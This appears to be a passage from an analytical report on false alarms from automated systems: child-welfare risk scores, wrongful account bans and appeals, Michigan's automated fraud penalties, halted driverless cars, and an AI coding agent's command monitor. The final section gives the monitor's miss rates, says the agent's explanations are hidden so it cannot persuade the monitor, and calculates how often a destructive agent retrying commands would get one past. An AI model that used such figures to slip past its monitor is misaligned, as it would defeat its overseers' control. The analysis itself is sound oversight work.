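| Hospital visits after the report | Change when teams could see the score | Chance of a difference this large if the score did nothing |
|---|---|---|
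| Injuries | −21% | 7% |
| Exposure to or abuse of drugs and alcohol | −44% | 6% |
| Emergency, urgent or trauma admissions | −13% | 11% |
| Assault or self-harm | −34% | 14% |
| Avoidable emergency visits | −12% | 34% |
| Confirmed maltreatment | −16% | 59% |

The first row amounts to about 34 fewer injury admissions per 1,000 children. None of the six results is statistically significant by itself at the usual 5% level. All six point in the same direction, but they aren't independent evidence, because a single visit can count in several rows.

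An index combining all six measures fell by 0.05 standard deviations, a difference that chance alone would produce just under 5% of the time. The researchers had chosen the six measures in advance, but not this way of combining them. They also had not planned their most striking comparison, in which the share of children in the worst 1% of the index fell by 60%. The trial makes it likely that showing the score protected some children, but the true reduction in injuries could easily be much smaller than 21%.

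The number of less urgent hospital visits didn't change detectably, so parents probably weren't avoiding hospitals out of fear of the agency, which would have made children look safer than they were.

### Why seeing the score helped

When the teams could see the score, they chose different children to investigate at every level of risk, and those children seem to have needed an investigator more. They didn't investigate more families overall, or more of the children with high scores.

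The best evidence comes from the children whose cases the teams dismissed. Nobody investigated these children, whether or not the team had the score, so any difference in how they fared must come from which children the teams dismissed. Dismissed children did slightly better when teams had the score, by 0.06 standard deviations on the harm index, but the difference was only marginally significant. Investigators also found injuries on about 11% of the children they visited when teams had the score, compared with 6% when teams didn't. The investigators didn't know the scores, so they had no reason to look harder for injuries when teams had them.

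The teams' notes suggest how this happened. When teams could see the score, their notes were about 4 percentage points more likely to mention siblings or custody, and about 4 points more likely to include words about time, such as "new", "prior" and "immediate". The improvement in children's health came almost entirely from hard cases, such as those in which the team noted uncertainty or talked for at least 15 minutes.

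Grimon and Mills think the score saved the teams from piecing together a long history, so they could focus more on what had changed. A family with ten old reports and a trivial new one may not need another visit, while a family with two old reports and a violent new boyfriend may. The Chicago list lacked this distinction between risk and benefit. However, the notes varied a lot in quality, and the trial can't rule out that any number on the screen would have drawn attention to the family's past.

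The size of the effect is a little surprising. Random assignment made the two groups equally vulnerable at the start. If the 70% of children whom the teams dismissed were 0.06 standard deviations less vulnerable, the 30% they investigated must have been about 0.14 more vulnerable. But those children ended up about 0.03 better off than the children investigated without the score. Each investigation must therefore have prevented about 0.17 standard deviations more harm than one made without the score. Children who went into foster care during the trial had an index 0.46 higher than other children. A gain of 0.17 is large for just choosing different families, so a repeat of the trial would probably find a smaller one.

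If the county had automatically investigated the 30% of children with the highest scores, the results would probably have been no better than those of teams who could see the score. The researchers reached this estimate even with assumptions that favoured the software. The automatic rule would also have led to more investigations of Hispanic and low-income families.

A default like Allegheny's, which applies only to the highest scores, is a milder version of the same idea. In Colorado, among children with a score of 20 whose cases teams dismissed, harm was almost 0.6 standard deviations above average when teams couldn't see the score, but only 0.1 above when they could. Showing the score thus achieved most of what a compulsory investigation could have, without forcing anyone to visit families who had already overcome the problems behind their high scores.

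The trial also found that when teams didn't have the scores, they were 60 percentage points more likely to investigate low-scoring Black children than other low-scoring children. This gap disappeared when teams had the scores. But the trial included only 170 Black children, and some groups in this comparison had as few as 23 children, so the true change in the gap could be far smaller.

### Why accuracy figures mislead

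Developers usually test a score by checking what later happened to the people it flagged. In child welfare, that outcome depends partly on what the agency does. If developers use removal from the home as the outcome, they will find it almost only in the records of children the agency investigated. Computer scientists call this the selective labels problem, because past decisions determine which cases get a label such as "removed".

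An invented example shows how much this can distort a test. Suppose 1,000 children are reported, half from families with long county records and half from families with short ones, and the same share of each group is in danger. Screeners investigate most of the children whose families have long records and few of the others.

| | Long county record | Short county record |
|---|---|---|
| Reported children | 500 | 500 |
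| Children whom a judge would remove after an investigation | 50 | 50 |
| Share that screeners investigate | 80% | 20% |
| Removals in the data | 40 | 10 |

A long record makes no difference to the risk, but in the data it appears to quadruple it. A tool that flags every family with a long record would appear to catch 80% of the children in danger but would actually catch half. A more accurate tool that also flagged the right families with short records would look worse, because many of its correct alarms would concern children whose cases nobody had investigated, and so would be counted as false.

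Training the software only on investigated families doesn't fully solve this. Screeners choose whom to investigate partly from what they hear on the call, which isn't in the software's data. If two families have identical records, screeners are more likely to investigate the one whose neighbour heard screaming. The investigated families are then in more danger than uninvestigated families with the same records, so the software will exaggerate the risk to the uninvestigated ones.

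A successful response can also make a true alarm look false. Suppose a caseworker finds a toddler alone with a father who has passed out drunk. She gets him treatment, a grandmother moves in, and the child stays at home. Since no removal follows, the alarm counts as a mistake in a test based on removals, and the software appears less accurate as the agency gets better at helping families.

Hospital records help test the scores because a child with a broken arm can end up in hospital whether or not anyone investigated the family. In Colorado, children with higher scores had more hospital visits of the kinds that suggest maltreatment, so the score contains information about harm. But hospital records don't show what would have happened to the same child if the screening decision had been different.

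A randomised trial can show what difference something makes to a group, though not whether a particular child would have been hurt without an investigation. It does this by making two groups alike apart from the thing researchers want to test. Grimon and Mills randomised access to the score, which is easier to defend than randomising investigations, because no family lost protection that the law required and the control group got the same treatment it would have had before the trial.

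Comparing families just above and just below the cut-off for a default investigation can also show the effect of investigations, without a trial. These families are much alike, but the agency investigates more of those above the line. Suppose the default raises the investigation rate from 50% to 70%, and the share of children who suffer an injury is 0.4 percentage points lower just above the line. The 20 extra investigations per 100 children must account for that difference, so each one lowers a child's risk of injury by 0.4/0.2, or 2 percentage points, on average. This works only if nothing else changes at the line, and the result applies only to families near it.

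### What an investigation does to a family

The Allegheny default provides such a line. Rittenhouse, Simon and Lacey (2025), in *Child Maltreatment Investigations and Family Well-being*, found that children just above the line had fewer injuries and more preventive health care in the two months after the report. The benefit seemed to come from the investigation itself, not from removing the child. A caseworker's visit may be enough to get a parent to lock up pills or take a baby to the doctor.

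Investigations also made it more likely that a parent went to jail, an effect left out of any calculation that counts only injuries. Jailing a violent father may be a relief to his child. But if a mother is jailed over an unpaid fine or some drugs at home, the family may lose its income and the child may lose a carer.

These findings suggest that B is positive for an investigation near the cut-off, at least in the short term. H is much harder to estimate, because hospital records don't measure fear. An innocent parent has to let a stranger question the children and open the fridge, knowing that the stranger could recommend taking the children away. Grimon and Mills acknowledge that investigations can be intrusive and traumatic. They cite an estimate that about 37% of American children undergo an investigation before adulthood, so even a small harm to each family adds up.

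The Colorado figures give a rough idea of how much good investigations would have to do to justify the needless ones. If investigators find an injury on 6% of the children they visit, about 16 visits find no injury for each one that does. If injuries were the only reason to investigate, the benefit of helping one injured child would have to outweigh the harm of 16 needless visits. With the screening score, it would have to outweigh the harm of 8. The actual threshold is lower, because a child who is hungry or whose parents are often unconscious may need help but have no injury to find.

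Agencies can also reduce H by choosing a milder response. The Colorado county sometimes offered voluntary services to families it didn't investigate, and Allegheny's staff can do the same. If a neglect report is about an empty fridge, the family may need a food bank more than an investigation. But voluntary services are a poor substitute for an investigation when the caller describes violence, because a parent who is hurting a child can turn them down.

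### What foster care does in borderline cases

In Allegheny, about 9% of the neglect reports that staff investigated ended in a child's removal within three months. A judge has to approve the removal, but a high score makes an investigation more likely, so it affects which children a judge can remove.

Children in foster care do badly on average, but they also come from the most dangerous homes. To separate the effect of foster care from the effect of the home, the economist Joseph Doyle compared Illinois children who happened to get strict investigators with those who happened to get lenient ones, the same method as in the study of Pittsburgh's psychiatric patients. In papers published in 2007 and 2008, he found that foster care reduced children's later earnings and increased crime. In the 2008 paper, placement made children in borderline cases two to three times as likely to enter the criminal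 justice system as adults.

*Temporary Stays and Persistent Gains* (Gross and Baron, 2021) used the same method on over 200,000 investigations of school-age children in Michigan between 2008 and 2016 and found nearly the opposite. Foster care reduced the share of children later reported as victims of abuse or neglect by 13 percentage points, from a baseline of about 26%. It also raised school attendance by 6% and maths scores by 0.36 standard deviations. Youth crime seemed to fall too, but that estimate was less precise.

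As in the Pittsburgh study, these results apply only to borderline cases, here the children whom a strict investigator would remove and a lenient one would not. The method also assumes that an investigator's strictness affects families only through removal. That is doubtful, because the person who decides on removal also helps decide which services the parents get. Gross and Baron therefore treat their main result as the combined effect of removal and the help parents receive.

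Help for the parents may explain much of the benefit. Children in the study spent 19 months in care on average, and while there they did no better than similar children who had stayed at home. The gains appeared three to five years after placement, when most were back with their parents. By then the parents had received services such as drug treatment, counselling or parenting classes, and they were less likely to mistreat children even years later. If parents would accept the same help without losing their children, much of the benefit might be available with far less harm. The Michigan results don't show whether parents would have accepted it.

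The results probably differ because the two states' foster care systems did. Children in Illinois stayed in care longer than in any other state at the time, and changed homes more often than in all but two. Elsewhere, agencies have since placed more children with relatives and shortened their stays. Gross and Baron found less evidence that the results differ because the borderline children did. Doyle also followed his subjects into adulthood, while many of the Michigan children were still at school, so some long-term harm could still appear in Michigan.

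For borderline children in Illinois, removal seems to have done more harm than good, so a more accurate score couldn't have justified it. In Michigan, removal may have been right for similar children. An agency that adopts another state's software therefore can't simply adopt that state's threshold too. It needs to know how its own foster homes affect the children it places in them.

Even the way researchers select cases can reverse a policy conclusion. Some earlier studies included only families in which the investigator had confirmed abuse. But the same investigator also recommends whether to remove the child, and a strict investigator is likely to confirm milder cases. When Gross and Baron repeated their analysis with only confirmed cases, the benefits of foster care looked much smaller.

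### Who kept the scores and who dropped them

Illinois dropped a commercial prediction tool in 2017. The Chicago Tribune reported that the software had rated more than 4,100 children as having at least a 90% chance of death or serious injury, and that it had missed some children who died. Caseworkers can't respond urgently to thousands of such warnings, so the warnings stop being useful.

Oregon stopped using its screening tool in 2022, amid concern about racial bias in such software. Allegheny County kept its tool, and in October 2026 still described it on its website as part of hotline staff's work. Los Angeles County and three Colorado counties, including the one in the trial, were using similar tools in 2024. Grimon and Mills estimate that the Colorado tool cost about $280,000 over two years, so price is unlikely to be the main obstacle to a large county adopting one.

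The Colorado trial is a good reason to show trained teams a score, but not to drop human judgment or adopt just any software labeled a risk model. The trial's social workers decided in groups, understood what the score left out and could overrule it. An overworked screener who decides alone and faces blame for every dismissed report might respond very differently to the same score.

An agency that drops the software may still use another risk assessment. Oregon switched to a checklist that staff fill in by hand, versions of which are used in about two-thirds of states. In a Californian comparison described by the Allegheny County Department of Human Services, about 75% of the children whom an algorithm ranked as highest-risk went into foster care, compared with 50% of an equally large group ranked highest by the checklist. That comparison also has the selective labels problem, because it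 uses foster care as the measure of danger. But caseworkers can also adjust their answers on a form to get the result they already wanted, as Gross and Baron note about Michigan's risk assessments.

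## What does a wrong account ban cost, and can an appeal repair it?

Most AI alarms end with a company closing an account rather than a visit from a caseworker or the police. Losing an account can still be serious, because many people keep their work, photographs and contacts in one account and use it to prove who they are elsewhere.

### A father and his Google account

In February 2021, a father in San Francisco photographed his young son's inflamed groin so a doctor could assess it remotely. The doctor prescribed antibiotics. Google's software flagged the picture as child sexual abuse material, and Google closed the father's account and reported him. The New York Times, which called him Mark, told his story in August 2022.

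Mark lost his emails, his former colleagues' contact details and the record of his son's first years, according to Gizmodo. Google also provided his phone service. Infopackets' *Google Bans User Over Image Stored on Phone* explains that without email or text messages, he couldn't receive the security codes for many of his other accounts.

The police served search warrants for everything in Mark's account, including his messages, searches and location history, and concluded that no crime had occurred. But the investigator couldn't reach Mark because his phone number and email address no longer worked, according to the Times report as quoted by Slashdot. Mark learned of the investigation from a letter in December. If the case had been less clear, the ban could have kept him from giving the explanation that would clear him and from retrieving any messages that supported it.

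Mark appealed to Google again, this time with the police report, and Google refused. Pixel Envy's *From 2022, on Google’s Account Locking Practices* notes that the Times also described a second father whose appeal had failed. The ban did Mark more lasting damage than the police investigation, which could have sent him to prison.

Google disabled more than 270,000 accounts over child abuse material in 2021, according to IAPP's *Google child abuse image detecting tool reports parents sending medical photos* (2022). If one in a thousand of those bans was a mistake, more than 270 people wrongly lost their accounts.

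A better image detector wouldn't prevent every such mistake, because an alarm about the files can be correct even when the user isn't dangerous. The app developer Mark Russo unknowingly uploaded abuse images to Google Drive as part of a widely used AI training dataset. He reported the dataset to a child safety organisation but still couldn't get into his accounts for months, according to 404 Media's *A Developer Accidentally Found CSAM in AI Data*.

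Freezing one part of an account can disrupt other parts. In November 2026, the developer Ed Andersen wrote that Google froze his payments account after he tried to pay for fried chicken with his phone. The freeze stopped his advertising income and suspended his YouTube channel from the programme that pays creators, according to *A Google account ban just went viral* (Sharma, 2026).

### Waves of wrongful bans

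Between May and July 2026, the chat service Discord wrongly banned about 8,400 accounts over harmless pictures, including chessboards and screenshots from the game Minecraft. GMX's *Discord apologises for bug which mistakenly banned over 8,000 accounts* (2026) quotes the company's explanation. Discord's software compares images with known harmful material, and a staff member reviews every match. The company meant to pause the user's uploads during the review, but a bug banned the user instead. The same bug kept the ban in place after staff had cleared the account.

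Discord had planned a sensible graded response, and its reviewers got these cases right, but their decisions didn't reach the system that was doing the harm. The same thing happened with the cancelled gun alert in Baltimore County. Windows Central's *We've unbanned everyone affected by this bug* (2026) reports that Discord says it has restored everyone, but that other users dispute this in a note attached to its announcement.

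The scale of the problem at Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, is harder to establish. By August 2025, more than 500 users had told the BBC that the company had wrongly banned them, often for supposedly breaking its rules on child sexual exploitation. The BBC's *Angry, confused and worried about police* describes a Dutch shop owner who lost clients along with an Instagram profile she had spent five years building. A man with advanced lung cancer lost access to his online support groups for 12 days. Meta admitted a problem with Facebook groups but denied a wider one. *Meta's AI moderation is wrongly banning accounts* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company was still making such mistakes a year later.

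A former teacher in London, whom the BBC calls Ryan, spent a month appealing against an accusation of child exploitation. The BBC understands that a human moderator then checked his account and confirmed the ban. At the end of July, Instagram apologised and restored it. Hours after the BBC asked Meta about his case, the company banned him again, this time from Facebook too. He worried that the police would knock on his door.

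### What appeal figures can't show

Anthropic banned 11.4 million accounts in the first half of 2026, according to its *System Trust and Reporting* (2026). Users filed about 398,000 appeals, and the company reversed 42,000 bans. In the previous six months, it had banned 1.45 million accounts, received 52,000 appeals and reversed 1,700 bans. The share of appeals that succeeded rose from about 3% to 11%. Anthropic may have been making more mistakes, or its reviewers may have got better at finding them.

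Users appealed against only about 3.5% of the bans. Anthropic reversed 11% of the bans that were appealed, which is 0.4% of all bans. These figures don't establish what share of all bans were wrong, because nobody outside the company knows how many of the bans that weren't appealed were mistakes.

The table shows how many wrongful bans would lead to 42,000 reversals under different assumptions, provided that reviewers never reinstate anyone who should stay banned.

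| Share of wrongly banned users who appeal | Share of their appeals that succeed | Wrongful bans | Share of all bans |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 100% | 42,000 | 0.4% |
| 50% | 50% | 168,000 | 1.5% |
| 10% | 50% | 840,000 | 7% |
| 3.5% | 50% | 2,400,000 | 21% |

The last row is probably too pessimistic. Anthropic also bans people for signing up from countries it doesn't serve, and a paying customer who has lost months of work has much more reason to appeal than somebody who has lost one of a thousand fake accounts. But the published figures are consistent with any of these rows.

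OpenAI's transparency page gives no worldwide totals for bans or appeals. The company publishes spreadsheets for the EU, but these count warnings as suspensions, according to its *2025 EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report Cover Letter*.

Larger platforms reverse far more of their decisions. Over two years, they overturned 30% of the 165 million decisions that EU users appealed, according to the European Commission's *Two years of Digital Services Act allows 50 million content moderation decisions* (2026). That figure includes decisions about posts as well as accounts. In the second half of 2025, TikTok reversed 46% of the decisions users complained about and YouTube just under 10%, according to Maynard's *DSA Appeals, By the Numbers*. The difference may be because TikTok makes more mistakes or because it is more willing to admit them.

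Reviewers can also repeat the original error, as Ryan's did. Many users believe that Meta uses AI for appeals as well as bans, and Constantin reports that it often does. Like any second check, an appeal is more useful if it includes new evidence, such as a doctor's letter, and the reviewer is willing to believe it.

At present, publicity seems to be better than evidence at getting accounts restored. Google rejected Mark's police report, but in November 2026 it restored another developer's account within a day of a post that millions of people saw. Sharma reports that Google called that ban a mistake by its systems for detecting hijacked accounts. Meta also restored several accounts after the BBC asked about them.

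A company could estimate its error rate by choosing bans at random, appealed or not, and having new reviewers examine them without knowing the original decision. If 5% of bans were wrong, a sample of 400 would be enough to estimate that rate to within about two percentage points. The reviewers would need to contact some of the users, because a medical photograph may look innocent only after someone explains it.

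### Michigan's automatic fraud penalties

A case from Michigan's unemployment agency shows what can happen when the penalty comes before the appeal. Between October 2013 and August 2015, the agency used software called MiDAS to accuse about 40,000 people of fraud. The state later acknowledged that nobody had checked the software's conclusions and that it had imposed large fines automatically, according to Bridge Michigan's *Michigan judge approves $20 million settlement for jobless claimants* (2024).

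Michigan admitted that 93% of the fraud findings made by its unemployment agency's software were wrong when no human reviewed them, according to InsuranceNewsNet's *Suit settled over false fraud claims against Michigan's jobless*. That is about 13 false accusations for each true one. The agency cut off people's benefits and took money from their wages and tax refunds. *Case Over the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's Faulty Automated System Finally Settled* (Carr, 2024) reports that some lost their homes or went bankrupt. Lawyers who challenged the accusations found that the state had no evidence for them.

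The state auditor found that only 8% of appeals ended with the fraud finding upheld. But Open Minds' *Michigan’s Automated Unemployment Claims System Wrongly Accused At Least 20,000 Of Fraud* (2017) reports that in 2014 the agency hadn't properly notified the people it accused, so they couldn't appeal in time.

Some of the accused sued in 2015. In October 2022 the state agreed to pay $20 million, and a court gave final approval in January 2024, nearly nine years after the lawsuit began. According to the AI Incident Database, only about 8,100 people were eligible, because the settlement covered only those whose wages or other assets the state had seized on or after 9 March 2015. The state had already refunded money it took, but many people had spent their refunds on legal fees for their appeals, and a refund can't return a house that a bank has sold.

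Notice before the penalty would have let people answer first, but people who really are cheating, or dangerous, can carry on in the meantime. Suppose the choice is between banning a user at once, with an appeal afterwards, and giving seven days' notice, and that innocent users always clear themselves, either during the notice period or on appeal. The table shows how much worse a day of access for a guilty user must be than a day of lockout for an innocent one before banning first is better.

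| Share of alarms that are true | If an appeal takes 1 day | If an appeal takes 65 days |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.02 times as bad | About as bad |
| 50% | 0.1 times as bad | 9 times as bad |
| 7% | Twice as bad | About 120 times as bad |

Fast appeals make immediate bans much easier to defend, but the case for banning first is weaker than the table suggests because many innocent people never appeal, or lose when they do. In Michigan, 7% of the unreviewed accusations were true, and appeals were slow. Paying a cheat for another week couldn't have done 120 times as much harm as a week's penalty did to an innocent person, and the state could have reclaimed the money later.

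A notice doesn't help if the penalty starts during the investigation, as it does when missing payments leave someone unable to pay the rent. By December 2022, the same agency had about 800,000 open fraud investigations and hadn't made the payments in nearly 80% of them, according to Michigan Capitol Confidential.

### What the EU requires

Under the EU's Digital Services Act, a platform that removes a post or suspends an account must give its reasons and tell the user how to challenge the decision. It must also review complaints itself, and it can't leave those reviews entirely to software. The user can also take the dispute to an independent body certified by an EU country. This is normally free for the user because the platform pays, but the body can't force the platform to follow its decision.

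These remedies mostly come after the penalty. The Act requires platforms to warn users before suspending them for repeatedly posting plainly illegal material, but a ban under a company's own rules can take effect immediately.

Outside appeal bodies have struggled to review bans. Appeals Centre Europe had received more than 5,000 eligible disputes about suspended accounts by March 2026, according to its *Transparency Report* (2026), but platforms supplied the content it needed in fewer than 150. It disagreed with the platform in 35% of those. That figure doesn't measure how often bans are wrong, because users chose which bans to dispute and platforms determined which ones it could examine.

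When a platform sends nothing, Appeals Centre Europe can decide for the user by default. It did so 7,378 times in a year, out of about 10,300 decisions. It ruled against platforms 88% of the time when these defaults are counted, compared with 59% when it could see the content. Maynard's figure of 85.5% for all the outside bodies together therefore probably reflects missing files as much as bad decisions by platforms.

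Winning an appeal may not restore the account. *State of Play of DSA Dispute Settlement* (Eder, Russo and colleagues) reports that after disputes heard by the German body User Rights, TikTok's handling of the content matched the body's rulings in almost 90% of cases, while Meta's matched in about 13%. Eder and Russo work for User Rights, which has an interest in platforms obeying it, but the gap is too wide to dismiss. The European Commission can fine companies up to 6% of global revenue for breaching the Digital Services Act, according to RPC's *Commission presses platforms on appeals notice and action and transparency under DSA* (2026).

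Appeals Centre Europe takes 65 days on average. It covers six social media platforms but no chatbots, and it can't accept disputes about child abuse material or hacked accounts. It couldn't have helped Mark or Ryan even if they had lived in the EU. People facing the most serious accusations therefore have fewer ways to appeal, though they have the most to lose from a mistake.

### Milder steps and the case for banning at once

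Some accounts deserve an immediate ban. In June 2026, the Oversight Board, which Meta created to review its decisions, ruled on a permanent ban for the first time. The banned Instagram user had more than 70,000 followers and had twice posted a journalist's face with a bullseye over it. The Board's decision, *Account Ban For Targeting Public Figures* (2026), upheld the ban because leaving the account open would have exposed the journalist to more threats from him and his followers. Meta had acted only after she complained to employees she knew.

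The board criticised Meta for having no step on Instagram between blocking live broadcasts and permanently banning an account. Meta had stopped this man from going live ten times, but he made his threats in ordinary posts. The board suggested a read-only mode, in which a user can see an account but not post. That would stop public threats about as well as a ban does and, unlike a permanent ban, would let Meta easily change its decision later.

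A company can also restrict only the service that somebody misused. Google says this is its standard approach when people break the rules for its AI products, and that it warns them first. Anthropic lets people it has banned for breaking its usage policy log in to export their data. Allowing exports costs the company little and removes much of the harm to a wrongly banned customer, though it doesn't restore the tool they need for work.

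The hardest cases involve child abuse. Google's *What is CSAM?* describes a report about a single known image that led police to a man who was abusing children in his care. Three children were rescued. A warning might have prompted him to destroy evidence, so notice before action would be a bad policy here. But the report led police to the children, and that didn't require Google to delete his data or cut off his phone. Google could block uploads and sharing, preserve the account for investigators, and let its owner receive calls and security codes. Some abusers would use those calls to reach children, so the police may sometimes need the phone cut off too.

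A ban also may not stop someone from returning or posting elsewhere. OpenAI bans a user's other accounts and tries to detect new ones, but it missed the Tumbler Ridge attacker's second account. The man who threatened the journalist kept posting on other companies' platforms, though to a much smaller audience.

This lowers the benefit of a ban. In the earlier example of permanent closure, B and H were both 10, which gave a threshold of 50%. If half of the dangerous users immediately open new accounts and do as much harm as before, B falls to 5 and the threshold rises to 67%. If the company also loses track of people whose plans it would otherwise have noticed, B falls further. Innocent users who obey the ban stay locked out, and some people told the Oversight Board that when they opened a new account, Meta banned it for evading the first ban.

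## When does stopping an AI agent in mid-task do damage?

A halt means stopping an AI agent's run before its task is complete. Because the agent works on other people's files, servers and databases, a halt can leave them in a condition nobody planned, whereas a suspended account usually stays as its owner left it. A halt therefore has its own harms and benefits.

Suppose an online shop asks an agent to move 10,000 customer records to a new database. The agent plans to lock the records so nobody can change them during the move, copy them, point the website at the new database and then remove the lock. If a monitor halts the agent after it has copied 6,000 records, the lock may stay on because the agent is no longer running to remove it, and customers then can't place orders. An employee can remove the lock by hand, but first has to find out which records have moved, and the copying may have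 to start again.

If the alarm was false, all of this damage counts towards H. If it was true, the damage reduces B, because the shop has to repair a half-finished move as well as deal with a misbehaving agent.

### Safe states

A system is in a safe state if people can leave it as it is without it causing damage. The shop is in a safe state before the agent applies the lock and after the agent removes it, but not in between. Someone who receives an alarm during the copying must either let a suspect agent continue to the next safe state or stop it and leave the shop in an unsafe one. Hospital staff face the same problem if they start to doubt a surgeon in the middle of an operation.

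Databases offer some protection through transactions, which are groups of changes that take effect either all together or not at all. If the agent stops partway through a transaction, the database discards the unfinished changes. But a transaction usually covers only one database. If the agent has also changed a website or emailed customers, undoing those actions is a separate and often harder problem.

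Whether a state is safe also depends on what is happening nearby. A car stopped in a traffic lane may bother nobody at 3 a.m. but block an ambulance at 5 p.m. Makers of driverless cars have faced this problem on public roads, and two accounts of what went wrong in San Francisco are unusually detailed.

### The Cruise car that pulled over

On the evening of 2 October 2023, a driverless car run by General Motors' subsidiary Cruise was crossing a junction next to a Nissan with a human driver. The Nissan hit a woman crossing the road and threw her into the Cruise car's path. The Cruise car's software had lost track of her by then. It detected only that something was in the road ahead, treated it as a possible pedestrian and braked too late. The car hit her at 18.6 mph, ran over her with a front wheel and stopped within two seconds.

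About a twentieth of a second later, the car moved off again. *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (Koopman, 2024) explains that the software had mistaken the crash for a side impact, and Cruise had programmed it to pull out of the traffic lane after a side impact. The car dragged the woman, who was trapped underneath, 20 feet at up to 7.7 mph. It might have continued for 100 feet, but her body made a wheel slip, and the software treated this as a fault and stopped the car. She survived with severe injuries.

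The car was trying to reach what engineers call a "minimal risk condition". Koopman, a safety researcher at Carnegie Mellon University, points out that the term only means a stable stop that reduces the risk of a crash. The remaining risk doesn't have to be minimal. The car was much safer where it had first stopped than it was while moving to the kerb.

The car had also sent Cruise's remote staff a request for help, but the software didn't wait for an answer. The staff connected within five seconds, while the car was still moving, so a short wait would probably have prevented the dragging.

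A rough calculation shows how confident the software should have been that nobody was trapped before it moved the car. *Lessons from the Cruise Robotaxi Pedestrian Dragging Mishap* (Koopman, 2024) cites a reported settlement of $8 million to $12 million for the woman. Suppose dragging a trapped person does $10 million of harm, and waiting a minute for advice costs other drivers $100 in delays. Moving at once is then better only if the chance that someone is trapped is below 1 in 100,000. The software had no basis for that much confidence, because the car had just hit a possible pedestrian and the software had lost track of her.

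Koopman suggests that Cruise may have programmed the car to pull over because officials and the public had complained for months about its cars blocking roads. The investigators whom Cruise hired gave no reason for pulling over other than to reach a minimal risk condition. Parts of their report are redacted, and Koopman advises readers to assume that it presents the company as favourably as possible.

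Cruise recalled the software on all 950 of its cars in November 2023. According to the recall notice from the US road safety regulator, NHTSA (2023), the software could wrongly move a car to the roadside after a crash. Krisher (2023) reported that the updated cars stay where they are in similar cases. Koopman would go further and forbid any movement until the software has located everyone nearby, including anyone under the car.

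### The Waymo cars that waited

Two years later, driverless cars in the same city did harm by staying where they were. On 20 December 2025, a power cut turned off many of San Francisco's traffic lights. Cars run by Waymo, Google's sister company, treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, but sometimes wait for a remote employee to confirm that they can go. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) says the company introduced these checks out of caution when it first put its cars on the road.

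The cars crossed more than 7,000 dark junctions that day. But from about 5 p.m., they sent requests faster than the staff could answer them, and some cars sat waiting at junctions. Waymo (2026) told California regulators that 829 of its cars had operated in the affected area between noon and 11 p.m. They made 1,593 stops of at least two minutes, and drove on by themselves after over 96% of them. Ordinary congestion caused some of the stops, so the total overstates the harm from the backlog.

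*Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026) lists 42 reported incidents involving driverless cars that afternoon and evening, compared with six the previous Saturday. A stopped Waymo car delayed an ambulance by 40 minutes. Another blocked firefighters on their way to a fire. Emergency dispatchers called Waymo's hotline 31 times and spent more than two and a half hours on these calls, mostly on hold.

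Waymo suspended its taxi service at 5:55 p.m., but the city received the most reports between 6 and 8 p.m. The suspension stopped new trips without immediately clearing the cars that were already stuck. Waymo also told its fleet to pull over and park. A parked car is much safer for other road users than one waiting at a junction, but a car can pull over only if the road ahead is clear.

Each car's decision to wait was reasonable by itself, but it caused trouble when many cars made it at once. Suppose ten employees can each answer two requests a minute. If cars send 15 requests a minute, nobody waits long, but if they send 25, the queue grows by five a minute. After half an hour, 150 cars are waiting and a new request takes more than seven minutes to be answered. A company that tests its cars one at a time, or in small power cuts, won't see this backlog.

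The stopped cars also blocked one another. Stanford CIS, a centre for internet law, notes that staff may have to free particular cars first, which is difficult if the software treats each car as independent.

Waymo has since added an alert for sudden increases in requests, and it can now mark an area as having a power cut. In a regional outage, cars that reach dark traffic lights "don't even need to reach out to remote assistance", a Waymo director told city supervisors, according to ABC7 News' *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage* (2026). This should prevent the same backlog, but it also removes a check by remote staff when junctions are most chaotic. Whether this makes the roads safer depends on how often those staff were right to tell a car to keep waiting.

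Cruise may have programmed its car to move because stopped cars blocked traffic, and Waymo's cars blocked traffic because Waymo had programmed them to wait. Neither stopping nor moving is always safe. After a collision, a car should stay put until somebody has checked underneath it, but if it is holding up an ambulance at a junction where the traffic lights are out, it should get out of the way.

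### Blocking one command instead of halting the run

Software agents have one advantage over cars here, because a monitor can often block a single command and let the rest of the work continue. Claude Code's auto mode, which blocked the deletion of old branches in our first example, works this way.

The agent can read and search files, and edit those in the project folder, without any check, since the user can review the edits later. Riskier commands go to the monitor. Its first stage outputs only yes or no and errs towards blocking. If it flags a command, a second stage reasons before deciding. Both stages receive the user's messages and the agent's commands, but Anthropic removes the agent's own explanations so that it can't persuade the monitor to approve a command.

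With both stages, auto mode wrongly blocks 0.4% of harmless commands and misses 17% of dangerous ones. The 17% figure comes from only 52 real cases, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 9% to 30%. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the monitor had detected the danger but wrongly classed the command as one the user had agreed to. For example, a user who asks the agent to clean up a proposed change to the code hasn't necessarily agreed to let it overwrite the project's history.

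Even at 0.4%, false blocks add up over a long run. If each one ended the run, and the errors were independent, the chance of finishing a harmless run would be 0.996 multiplied by itself once for each checked command:

| Commands checked in a harmless run | False blocks on average | Runs wrongly stopped if one block ends the run |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.2 | 18% |
| 200 | 0.8 | 55% |
| 500 | 2 | 87% |

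Auto mode halts the agent only after three blocks in a row or 20 in total, so the agent usually has to retry just once after a false block. If false blocks were independent of each other, auto mode would wrongly halt about one in 30,000 runs of 500 commands.

The errors probably aren't independent, because a monitor that misclassifies a command may also misclassify the next attempt. Suppose 30% of retries after a false block are wrongly blocked too. A run of 500 commands then has about two false blocks that could start a series, each with a 9% chance of reaching three in a row. Auto mode would wrongly stop about one such run in six, which is far more than one in 30,000 but far less than 87%.

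Letting the agent continue can also do harm. If it is trying to do something destructive, the monitor might miss any new attempt. With a 17% miss rate and independent errors, the monitor would miss at least one of three attempts 43% of the time.

Halting the agent after the first block would prevent these later attempts, but would usually be a mistake if dangerous commands are rare. If one command in 10,000 is dangerous, the monitor blocks about 48 harmless commands for each dangerous one it blocks. Even if every agent that issues a dangerous command keeps trying, two more attempts would get one past the monitor only 31% of the time. Halting after the first block is therefore worthwhile only if a dangerous command that gets through does at least about 155 times as much damage as a lost run.

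Three blocks in a row are stronger evidence than one, but how much stronger depends on how often the monitor repeats its mistakes. If the monitor also blocks 30% of harmless retries, only about 14% of agents with three blocks in a row are dangerous in this example, which is a good reason to ask the user what to do before ending the run. When no user is present, auto mode ends the run anyway, and there may be nobody to clean up a half-finished task.

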